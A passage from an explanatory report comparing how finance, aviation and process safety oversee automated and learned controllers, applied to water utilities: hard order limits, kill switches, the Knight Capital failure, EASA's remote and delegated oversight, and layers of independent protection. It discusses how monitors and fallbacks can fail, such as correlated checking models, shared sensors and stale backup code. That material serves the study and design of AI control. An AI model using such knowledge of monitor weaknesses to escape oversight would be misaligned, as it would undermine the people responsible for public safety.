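The cost may be a bigger obstacle. PIC/S expects process experts, quality staff, data scientists and IT specialists to work closely together, and a small utility may have no data scientists or IT specialists. A supplier could do much of the testing but would have to repeat a good part of it at each site, because the water differs from one treatment works to another. The utility would still need someone able to review the results.

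## The view from finance: hard limits, independent challenge and a kill switch

A trading firm's programs may send a thousand orders in the second or two it takes a person to read one, so nobody can approve them all beforehand, whereas a drug company can hold a batch in the warehouse while somebody checks it. Market regulators instead require firms to put automatic limits on what a program can do and to have a way of stopping it at once. Bank supervisors have added critical review of models by experts who did not build them.

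### Why nobody approves each trade

Investors normally reach a stock exchange through a broker, who used to handle their orders before they got there. By 2010 some brokers were letting customers' computers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, without any checks. Traders called this "naked" access. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not know about them and could not stop them.

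In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) calculated how much a faulty trading program could order before staff noticed. Automated programs could already send more than 1,000 orders a second. A program that malfunctioned and kept ordering 300 shares at $20 each could place 120,000 orders, worth $720 million, if staff took two minutes to notice. Two minutes would be a quick response for an on-call operator at a waterworks.

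Human approval of each order would not solve this. If a person needed ten seconds to check an order, a program sending 1,000 a second would keep 10,000 people busy, and prices would have moved before they finished. The SEC's solution was to have people set limits in advance and have software apply them to every order before it reaches the market. People still decide how much the firm can afford to risk, but they have time to think about it.

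### Limits that the broker must control

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. The price and size checks can apply to single orders or to a short run of them, which matters because a runaway program can do great damage with orders that each look normal.

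These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's assurance that it has its own checks is not enough. A broker may delegate some regulatory checks, but not the financial limits, to a customer that is also a registered broker. The delegating broker remains responsible for the whole system and must review the controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify that they comply.

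The European Union's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known in the industry as RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6). It covers more of an algorithm's life cycle. Firms must test algorithms away from the live market (Article 7), and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each launch or substantial update (Article 5). Firms must also record when each material software change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Before launch, they must limit the number of securities the algorithm can trade, the size of its positions and the number of markets it can use (Article 8).

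Once the algorithm is trading, Article 15 requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages sent. Firms must also count how often a strategy has run. After a preset number of repetitions, the system switches itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. That person therefore approves the restart while the program is stopped and there is time to look.

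Article 16 requires real-time monitoring by the trader in charge and by a risk function that does not report to that trader. Alerts must appear within five seconds of an event. In that time, the faulty program in the SEC's example would send 5,000 orders worth $30 million, so alerts can only supplement the automatic limits.

Article 12 requires a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the markets it uses. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so Article 14 also requires plans for managing the firm's remaining orders and positions. The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading.

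Each year, the firm must assess and validate its own systems (Article 9). Its risk managers write the report, internal auditors (if the firm has any) audit it, and senior management approves it. The firm must also test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months (Article 10).

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, when the market access rule had applied to it for about a year, one of its programs ran out of control. The SEC describes the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of the findings.

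The program was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was filled.

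In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. Technicians installed the code in stages from 27 July, and one technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

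There was a warning on the morning the new programme began. Between about 8:01 and the market opening at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders for 212 customer orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were filled but did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, the router's orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second.

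Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account holding the positions had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could block orders. The account also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

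Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. It lost more than $460 million on them, or about $10 million per minute of the fault. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

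The missing control was an automatic limit at the last point before orders reached the market. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have shown the fault almost at once. A firm-wide capital threshold connected to order entry would have stopped the orders even if nobody understood the fault. The SEC also points out that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident, but a limit contains even mistakes that nobody has thought to check for.

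Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data left over from a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether it needed broader protection against erroneous orders.

Its compliance reviews were equally narrow. Staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that Knight complied with the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, but not that its controls did comply. An annual certificate is weak evidence of safety if nobody has tried to make the system fail. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

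The router was conventional software, and engineers could have read every line of it, but it kept trading for about 45 minutes while they looked for the fault. A learned controller would probably be harder to diagnose, which makes limits that work without a diagnosis more valuable.

### Reviewing the models themselves

An order limit does not prevent poor decisions that stay within it. A bank whose model underestimates how many borrowers will default could make bad loans for years without exceeding any limit on a single loan. Supervisors call this danger model risk.

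The standard American guidance on model risk was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks commonly keep an inventory of the models they are using or developing. They also judge each model's materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what it is for. A highly material model needs rigorous review, though occasional attention may be enough for one of little importance.

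That review is called effective challenge. The reviewers need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. If an engineer at a waterworks reports to the manager who bought the controller, the engineer might have the expertise but would probably lack the independence.

Reviewers compare the model's outputs with what happened, which bankers call outcomes analysis. A waterworks with a chlorine analyser can do this sooner than a bank, which may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when customers, data or markets change.

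The regulators also ask banks to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, because one error could affect them all. A city that ran the same learned controller at 35 sites would face an extreme form of this risk. Every copy could misjudge snowmelt, for example, even if the controller had tested well at all 35 sites.

SR 26-2 is more permissive on timing than the draft medicines rules. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it tells those affected about the model's limitations and applies suitable controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

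The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

It also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", but still covers other kinds of AI model. If the guidance applied to plant controllers, it would cover a trained model that forecast chlorine demand but not Joo and Kim's language-model agents. The German heating policy is harder to classify, because it acts by itself and the footnote excluding agentic AI does not define "agentic". The guidance also excludes software that simply follows fixed rules, so Knight's router might not have counted as a model. Because of these gaps, reviewing models cannot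 replace limits on what software can do.

In April the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The regulators do not appear to have issued it by early December. Examiners had nonetheless begun asking about banks' use of AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to reverse the regulators' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance.

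The OCC partly filled the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is the federal government's new term for all artificial intelligence, not only systems that outperform people. The OCC (2026) suggests that controls should be stronger where failure would do more harm, however simple or sophisticated the technology. A basic program that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, a short script that sets a chlorine dose deserves more scrutiny than a large language model that summarises maintenance reports.

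According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amount of human involvement may also depend on how many decisions the system makes and whether anyone can reverse them. A person on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. For the most consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may test its arrangements for suspending the system and operating without it. These are suggestions to examiners and create no new requirements for banks.

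### What happens when a water supply cannot pause

Exchanges provide a safeguard beyond the individual firm because they can stop trading. Under rules that US exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash of May 2010, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index can pause the whole stock market for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes it for the day. Exchanges can also cancel some plainly erroneous trades. The remaining losses are financial, and a firm's capital is there to absorb them. Knight's owner merged with another trading company within a year, but the failure did not make its customers ill, as a failure in water, food or hospital infrastructure could.

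A city cannot suspend its water supply in the same way. Firefighters need pressure in the hydrants, and when pressure drops, dirty groundwater can enter the pipes through leaks. A single facility can stop for a while if storage tanks and other sources can replace its output, which makes the automatic shutdown at Guelph's Emma Well workable. That reserve is limited, and it would be much less useful if one faulty controller shut down several wells at once.

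Supporters of the finance approach can reply that the limits are what carry over, not the halt. A limit blocks a bad order before it leaves the firm, so if Knight's had worked, nobody would have needed to pause anything. Plant software could check each command in the same way, and a controller that acts every 15 minutes leaves ample time for the check. Joo and Kim's gate already does much of this for an air-handling plant. Most of the trading controls have a plausible counterpart in chlorine dosing:

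| Control in trading | Possible counterpart in chlorine dosing |
|---|---|
| Block orders priced too far from the market | Reject a dose too far from what simple flow-based dosing would give |
| Cap the size of an order | Set a highest and a lowest permitted dose |
| Cap the whole firm's exposure | Cap the total water drawn from a shared source by all sites |
| Switch off a strategy after repeated runs | Disable the controller after several changes in the same direction, until an operator restarts it |
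| Compare orders sent with orders received | Compare the chlorine used with the amount the dose and flow imply |

The reply is persuasive, but the limits would need more work than they do in trading. If software blocks an order, the firm does not trade, which is usually safe, but a pump keeps running after a dosing command is blocked, so a dosing limit must also supply a safe replacement value.

Dose limits also have to change with temperature and contact time. The Oregon utility's cold-weather chlorine level would pass most fixed range checks, but it was too low. An engineer could program the limit check to recalculate the minimum continuously. The calculation would rely on a temperature sensor, and if the controller used the same sensor, one bad reading could make both the limit and the dose wrong. Process safety engineers use separate sensors for this reason.

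The requirement for exclusive control transfers easily to infrastructure and would be worth copying. A utility that rents its controller as an online service should set the limits itself, in equipment that the supplier cannot alter. Otherwise a single faulty update from the supplier could change the controller and also remove the limits that protect against its errors.

A kill switch can also work in a waterworks, provided that it disconnects the controller and leaves the water running. The fallback may itself be faulty, however, as it was at Knight, where staff were watching and had the power to intervene but returned the servers to an earlier version of the software that contained the fault. A waterworks' old dosing program could become unsafe much as Power Peg did, if engineers changed the equipment around it while it sat unused. Suppose they replaced a flowmeter that reported litres per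 second with one that reported litres per minute, and updated only the learned controller. When somebody pressed the switch, the old program would read the flow as 60 times its true value and try to inject 60 times too much chlorine. Regular supervised runs on the fallback would reveal the error, and a maximum dose set in separate equipment would limit the overdose if those runs missed it.

Effective challenge is harder for a small utility to copy, because it may employ nobody who can criticise a learned model, let alone somebody independent of the people who run it. RTS 6 allows an outside party to carry out the independent real-time monitoring if that party does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. Several utilities could share a reviewer on similar terms, but each would have to give that reviewer the authority to have its controller switched off.

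## The view from aviation: certify the system and design the oversight

If someone switches off a computer that is flying an airliner over the ocean or running a waterworks, something else has to take over. Aviation regulators therefore approve the aircraft as a whole, including its backups and the crew's part in using them, before it carries passengers. They ask for more evidence where a failure would do more harm. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the EU, is adapting this approach to trained models, including some that would run with nobody watching.

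### Evidence graded by consequence

Engineers list the ways each function of an aircraft could fail, which they call failure conditions, and the effects of each. A blank altitude display is one failure condition, and a display that shows the wrong altitude without warning is another, usually worse. European and American rules for large airliners grade these conditions by severity.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Development assurance level |
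|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller margins or slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | A failed reading light, for example | No limit | E |

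The one-in-a-billion figure comes from old accident records. Serious accidents from operational and aircraft-related causes happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one serious accident in 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the limit equally among them.

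For hardware, engineers can often show by calculation that a design meets the target. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation does not work for programming mistakes, because two computers running the same program contain the same mistake from the first flight and will both go wrong when the conditions that trigger it arise.

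Regulators therefore require more rigorous development as the severity of a failure rises, rather than an estimate of the probability of a software mistake. The letters in the table stand for these levels of rigor. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires tests that run every statement in level C code. At level B, the tests must also take every branch. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

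How engineers grade a fault's severity depends partly on how they expect people to respond. A fault that the crew corrects easily might count as major, but it could be catastrophic if they misread it, as pilots did in the two 737 MAX accidents. A waterworks would face the same problem if it assumed that an on-call operator would answer every alarm.

### Why tracing fails for a trained model

The software standard relies on tracing each requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. Reviewers can then question any code that has no matching requirement. Such a review could have caught Knight's abandoned Power Peg function.

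In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, the aerospace engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain why the chain breaks for neural networks. Nobody can read a network's weights (its adjustable numbers) and link each one to a requirement. The usual measure of test coverage, which in ordinary software shows how much of the code the tests have reached, is also almost meaningless for a network. Every neuron takes some part in processing every input, so a single test can score 100%.

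In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepts that passing requirements down from a system to its parts may not fully describe a learned system's behaviour. A waterworks, for example, could require its controller to keep chlorine at the outlet within a certain range, but it could not divide that requirement among the weights of the controller's neural network.

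### A declared domain and assurance of the learning

EASA's substitute for tracing starts with developers describing the operating domain, first for the whole system and then in more detail for the model. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, calls this a proxy for traceability. It lets engineers tell whether the model was operating in the conditions it was built for, even though they may not be able to tell which rule produced an output.

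For a chlorine-dosing model, the domain would include ranges for temperature, flow and cloudiness. It would also have to cover combinations of these, because checking each reading separately could miss gaps in the training data. The data might include plenty of examples of cold water and of cloudy water but hardly any of water that was both, which a sudden thaw brings.

Developers must then show that the model learned properly within this domain. EASA calls this learning assurance. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it as planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process until there is enough confidence that the model meets its requirements and copes with unfamiliar inputs and disturbances. Engineers set quality requirements for the data, document how they produced each version of the model, and test it on independent data. They must also put a measurable bound on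 how much worse it could perform on data it has not seen.

Much of this resembles the draft medicines rules, but aviation pays more attention to moving the model from the training computer to the one on board, which is usually much less powerful. Developers must document any conversion and show that it has not made the model worse. If the hardware later changes, they must reassess which evidence still holds. A utility could easily overlook this step if a supplier trained a network on a large server and then converted it to run on a small industrial computer that rounds numbers more coarsely.

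According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA aims for uncertainty that developers can bound and manage, rather than expecting them to verify everything a learned system might do. This is weaker assurance than level A provides for ordinary code, and EASA's first limits reflected that. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the agency would initially accept models only outside levels A and B, and only if developers had trained them offline on labelled examples. Developers also could not claim a lower level just because the model was a small part of a larger system. The German heating policy learned by trial and error, so it would have been ineligible even if its mistakes were harmless.

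The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has worked from individual applications instead. Collins Aerospace chose an easy one, a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation, so the network needed only level D. Collins described the network, its domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on how such evidence could meet its existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the low-stakes choice as deliberate, because it let Collins and the FAA work out what evidence to ask for without exposing flights to much risk. A utility could start the same way, with a model that advises on pump schedules, before using one to control chlorine dosing.

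### How much authority the model has

EASA also grades systems by how much they do without a person. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision. At Level 1, it assists a person, who still decides. At Level 2, it can select and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

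These levels are separate from the assurance levels. A Level 3 controller for an ornamental fountain might need little assurance, while a Level 1 adviser on chlorine doses might need a lot if operators usually accept its advice. EASA would let independent checking reduce the burden for one group of products, the AI-based tools that approved aviation organisations use in their work. Such a tool may not need its own qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This rule is sensible provided the checker has independent information.

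EASA says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the role to be workable, with suitable training, alerts, and means of override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. An applicant therefore has to design the oversight and defend it as part of the system.

### Remote and delegated oversight

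In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI for ten weeks of comment. The previous version, from 2024, covered only machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. The new one adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, so it covers operations where the user is far away or absent. It is the part of EASA's programme most directly relevant to unattended plants.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two parts of Level 3. At Level 3A, a person safeguards the system from a distance and can step in when it raises an alert. At Level 3B, no person is involved. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, written before Issue 03, distinguishes the two by override. A supervisor can override a 3A system where safety or security requires it, but nobody can override a 3B system. EASA's Guillaume Soudain told the magazine that full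 oversight of the design phase is mandatory even for 3B systems. People would work on a 3B system only before and after the operation.

EASA calls the Level 3A arrangement remote oversight. Guelph already does something similar at night, using conventional automation and an alarm that calls in an operator. Operators do not have to keep watching screens, and one person can cover several sites if their alarms seldom coincide. But this works only if the system detects when a person is needed. If a fouled sensor gives a falsely normal chlorine reading, the controller will not alert anyone. At least some alerts should therefore come from instruments that the controller does not use.

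Delegated oversight goes further by giving the human overseer's job to an independent technical system, which EASA calls an "operational oversight system". Engineers might build such a system using, for example, run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor checks commands and can switch to a proven backup.

Before engineers replace a human monitor, they have to work out what that person does. A waterworks operator compares readings with limits, which software does well, but may also smell the water, hear a worn pump, or take calls from customers whose taps are running brown. If the designers overlook those calls, the replacement will lack the information they provide. Engineers also need to check that the replacement is independent of the controller it monitors. A second network trained on the same records as the first could misjudge snowmelt in the same way, in which case its agreement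 would be little evidence that the first was right.

Delegated oversight is also legally doubtful outside aviation. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA intends both remote and delegated oversight to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. Remote oversight fits the article fairly well, since a person can still override the system. Delegated oversight fits only if a technical system can stand in for that person, and the article's wording, as the European Commission presents it, gives little support for that. EASA has some latitude because the act calls for it to write the requirements into aviation's own rules. A water company with a high-risk controller has no such agency to adapt the requirements for it, and would be unwise to assume that a technical system can serve as the human overseer.

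Responsibility is unsettled as well. EASA's list of questions for authorities includes who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

### Credit for making flying safer

Certifiers have traditionally considered what happens when a system fails, but not the accidents it might prevent. Suppose a new warning system would prevent ten crashes for each one it caused. If its required assurance level depended only on the crash it could cause, the system might be too expensive to build, and the ten crashes it would have prevented would still happen.

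As a remedy, EASA proposes a credit for net safety benefit. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. The credit would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take a system below a set minimum, and an EASA board would judge each case. Applicants could also gather evidence through "shadow operations", in which a system runs on real data to build up experience.

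The idea is appealing for infrastructure, where the existing controls are often mediocre, but an overall benefit can hide a new danger. The hypothetical dosing model under-dosed less often overall than the existing controls, yet its failures all came during snowmelt. Several hours of under-dosing in a row could make more people ill than the same number scattered over a year. A utility that wanted to adopt the credit would therefore have to show a benefit in each important set of conditions, and it should count only safety, not savings.

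Issue 03 is somewhat more permissive about large language models than the draft medicines rules are. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* notes that Issue 03 could allow ready-made models, subject to strict limits on how critical their task is.

### Which rules exist so far

EASA's concept papers are not law, but in November 2025 it published a formal proposal, the notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07. The proposal would give aviation its own detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, so they do not apply to the unattended operations that Issue 03 explores.

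Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is due to apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

The industry is writing a standard to go with the rules. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE in the United States, concluded in an earlier report that traditional development methods were not enough by themselves for machine learning. Its new standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to give developers an agreed process. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (June 2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, listed publication as planned for the end of 2026.

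Aviation's severity grades have been used for decades, but delegated oversight and the safety credit are still proposals. Aviation therefore does not yet offer utilities a complete set of rules for unattended learned controllers.

### Taking one pilot out of the cockpit

EASA has recently had to decide how much evidence it needs before allowing a pilot to be removed from the cockpit. Claims Journal's *Pilot Groups Raise Alarm About the Push for One-Person Cockpits on Flights* (2023) reports that Airbus and Cathay Pacific had researched more automation for the A350 that might let one pilot rest while the other stayed in the cockpit. Pilots' groups said such plans were driven by profit and put passengers at risk.

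EASA commissioned a study of flights with one pilot at the controls during cruise, and of the more ambitious idea of a single pilot for the whole flight. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, led the study. The researchers examined technical feasibility, operations, human factors and the overall effect on safety, using today's two-pilot flights as the standard, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, which carries a statement from the European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' body. They could not sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot at the controls during cruise would be as safe in current cockpits.

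A second pilot catches the first pilot's mistakes and can take over if the first pilot falls ill. A pilot asleep in a bunk can hardly catch mistakes, and can take over only after waking up, reaching the cockpit and working out what is going on.

The ECA took the project's final report as a clear sign that the single-pilot concept was not ready, but expected the debate to continue. In *Artificial intelligence in civil aviation*, the ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, maintain that AI must support pilots and not replace them. Pilots have jobs at stake and airlines have savings at stake, so the study is better evidence than either group's claims.

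The case that one pilot would be equally safe fell short, though the result does not show that one pilot would be less safe. That shortfall was enough to stall the idea because those who wanted to remove a pilot had the burden of proof. A utility could adopt the same rule before it stopped staffing its night shift. It would have to list everything the shift does, including the informal checks, and show how each job would be done instead.

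### Would the grading work outside aviation?

Aviation can do all this partly because of how it is organised. A few manufacturers build most of the world's airliners, and each can spread the cost of certifying a design over hundreds or thousands of nearly identical aircraft. Licensed crews train on the type of aircraft they fly, and investigators examine serious accidents. Waterworks, by contrast, are mostly one of a kind, with different source water, pipes and staff. A food factory may rearrange its lines every season, and hospital engineers often inherit several generations of ventilation equipment.

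People who favour the aviation approach can accept these differences and still defend requiring stronger evidence where failure would have worse consequences. A small utility may need this more, because it has less money for testing and has to spend it where failure would do the most harm. EASA offers a set of questions and a principle of proportionality, and does not suggest that others copy its model unchanged.

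A utility might have two learned controllers. One schedules pumps to use cheap electricity, and its mistakes might leave a storage tank lower than usual. The other sets the chlorine dose. If it failed and nothing else intervened, thousands of people could drink poorly disinfected water, so it would need far stronger evidence of safety. If an independent analyser shut the station down when chlorine was low, poorly disinfected water would reach customers only if both the controller and the shutdown failed. If only the controller failed, the station would stop supplying water, and the severity would depend on whether other wells could fill the gap. By the same reasoning, a pasteuriser's controller would need stronger evidence than a pallet wrapper's, and ventilation control in an operating theatre would need stronger evidence than in an office.

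The numerical targets transfer less well. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, which together run for about 438 million hours a year. If each had one dangerous failure condition with a probability of one in 10 million per hour, there would be about 44 such failures a year nationally. At one in a billion, there would be about one every two years. Water regulators would have to decide how many failures are tolerable and work backwards to an hourly target, as aviation did from its accident records. Their records would be poorer, because many people who fall ill from tap water never learn the cause.

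Someone other than the supplier also has to check the severity ratings, because a supplier has a reason to call its dosing controller's worst failure "major" when "catastrophic" would require more safety evidence. In aviation, the regulator reviews the classification. A small utility would need its regulator, or a reviewer it shares with other utilities, to do this.

The absence of licensed crews also affects how failures are classified. When classifying a failure, an aircraft designer may assume that a trained crew will respond, if there is good reason to expect it. A plant that is empty at night has no crew to respond, so the same controller fault may belong in a more severe class at night and would then need stronger evidence.

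## The view from process safety: separate protection that does not trust the controller

A plant that is empty at night needs protection that works without a crew. Engineers in chemical works and refineries have built such protection for decades. They assume that any control system will eventually make a mistake, and they install separate equipment to stop that mistake from hurting anyone. On this view, a utility has to prove that a device much simpler than the learned controller will act when the dose is dangerous, and that the controller cannot interfere with that device. It does not have to prove that the controller always picks a good dose.

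### Safety systems and their integrity levels

A safety instrumented system performs one or more safety functions, each guarding against a particular hazard. At a waterworks, one function might use a chlorine analyser, a relay that compares its reading with a fixed limit, and a switch that cuts power to the dosing pump. None of these parts would belong to the system that sets the dose. A dairy's diversion valve, which sends under-heated milk back for reheating, does a similar job.

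Such equipment is idle most of the time, so a fault can stay hidden until the plant needs the equipment. Engineers therefore estimate its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. For a single device, this is roughly half the rate of hidden faults multiplied by the time between tests. Suppose an automatic shutdown, known as a trip, develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. The probability is about 0.5 × 0.02 × 1, or 0.01, if technicians test it every year, and about 0.05 if they test it every five years.

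IEC 61508, the general international standard for such systems, and IEC 61511, its counterpart for the process industries, group these probabilities into safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
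| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These bands apply to equipment that has to act no more than about once a year. For equipment that acts more often, the standards instead limit the hourly rate of dangerous failures. As in aviation, a higher level also requires more rigorous design and checking.

### What an operator's response is worth

Engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to decide how much protection a hazard needs. They estimate how often one cause of one accident occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer of protection fails. *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a draft annex to IEC 61511 that sets out which layers may count. Each must reduce the risk at least tenfold, address a specific hazard, work independently of the other layers and allow regular testing.

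The annex works through the example of a chemical reactor that could rupture and cause a fire if it lost its cooling water, a loss that might happen once in ten years. The engineers multiply that frequency by 0.1 for each of four protections (temperature control, an operator's response to an alarm, control of ignition sources and restricted access) and by 0.01 for a relief valve, which brings the estimate down to once in 10 million years. They then consider a second cause, a failure of the temperature control itself. They can no longer count temperature control as protection, so the estimate is ten times worse. A learned controller would likewise get no credit for preventing an accident that its own error started.

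The annex assigns a failure probability of 0.1 to an operator responding to an alarm, meaning that engineers expect no more than one failure in ten. For a person under stress, it gives a probability of 0.5 to 1. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) still normally allows 0.1, and only if the site can show that its operators achieve it, for which a written procedure and a training course are not enough. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.)

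Bridges and colleagues accept a 0.1 probability that the operator's response fails on expert judgment alone if the operator has at least 15 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act, has clear instructions, can respond alone, and can see whether the response worked. Otherwise the site needs a calculation or results from drills. They give no credit if the operator has to diagnose a novel fault. An instruction to switch to the fallback whenever a certain alarm sounds could therefore qualify, but an instruction to work out what the learned controller is doing could not.

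The error probability also depends on practice. For an operator who practises a response *n* times a year, their formula puts it at roughly 0.0008 × (250/*n*)^0.6, which they then multiply by factors for fatigue, poor displays and other problems. One practice a year gives about 0.02. Written procedures that are no more than 75% accurate, which they call normal for the process industry, multiply that by 20 to give 0.44, far too high for any credit. Monthly practice would bring it just below 0.1. The formula is a consultancy's own adaptation of a method from nuclear power, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

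### A dosing error, layer by layer

Suppose that a learned controller orders a dangerous overdose of chlorine once a year, and that the utility will accept such an overdose reaching customers no more than once in 10,000 years. It has three layers of protection:

- An operator responds to an alarm, with a failure probability of 0.1.
- A trip with its own analyser stops the dosing pump, with a failure probability of 0.01.
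- The pump is physically too small to deliver a dangerous dose at normal flow. This earns 0.1, because the flow may be unusually low or somebody may fit a bigger pump.

The expected frequency is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years, which exactly meets the utility's target. The trip, which also works at night, reduces the frequency by a factor of 100, and the operator reduces it by a factor of ten. If the plant is unstaffed and the on-call operator cannot respond in time, the expected frequency rises to once in 1,000 years.

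Suppose that the alarm and the trip use the same analyser, and that the analyser accounts for half of the trip's failures. The probability that a faulty analyser disables both layers is then 0.005. Adding the cases where the layers fail separately gives about 0.0055, instead of the 0.001 that the utility assumed. An overdose would reach customers about once in 1,800 years. Under the usual rule, which is stricter and simpler, the utility may count only one of the two layers, and the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years.

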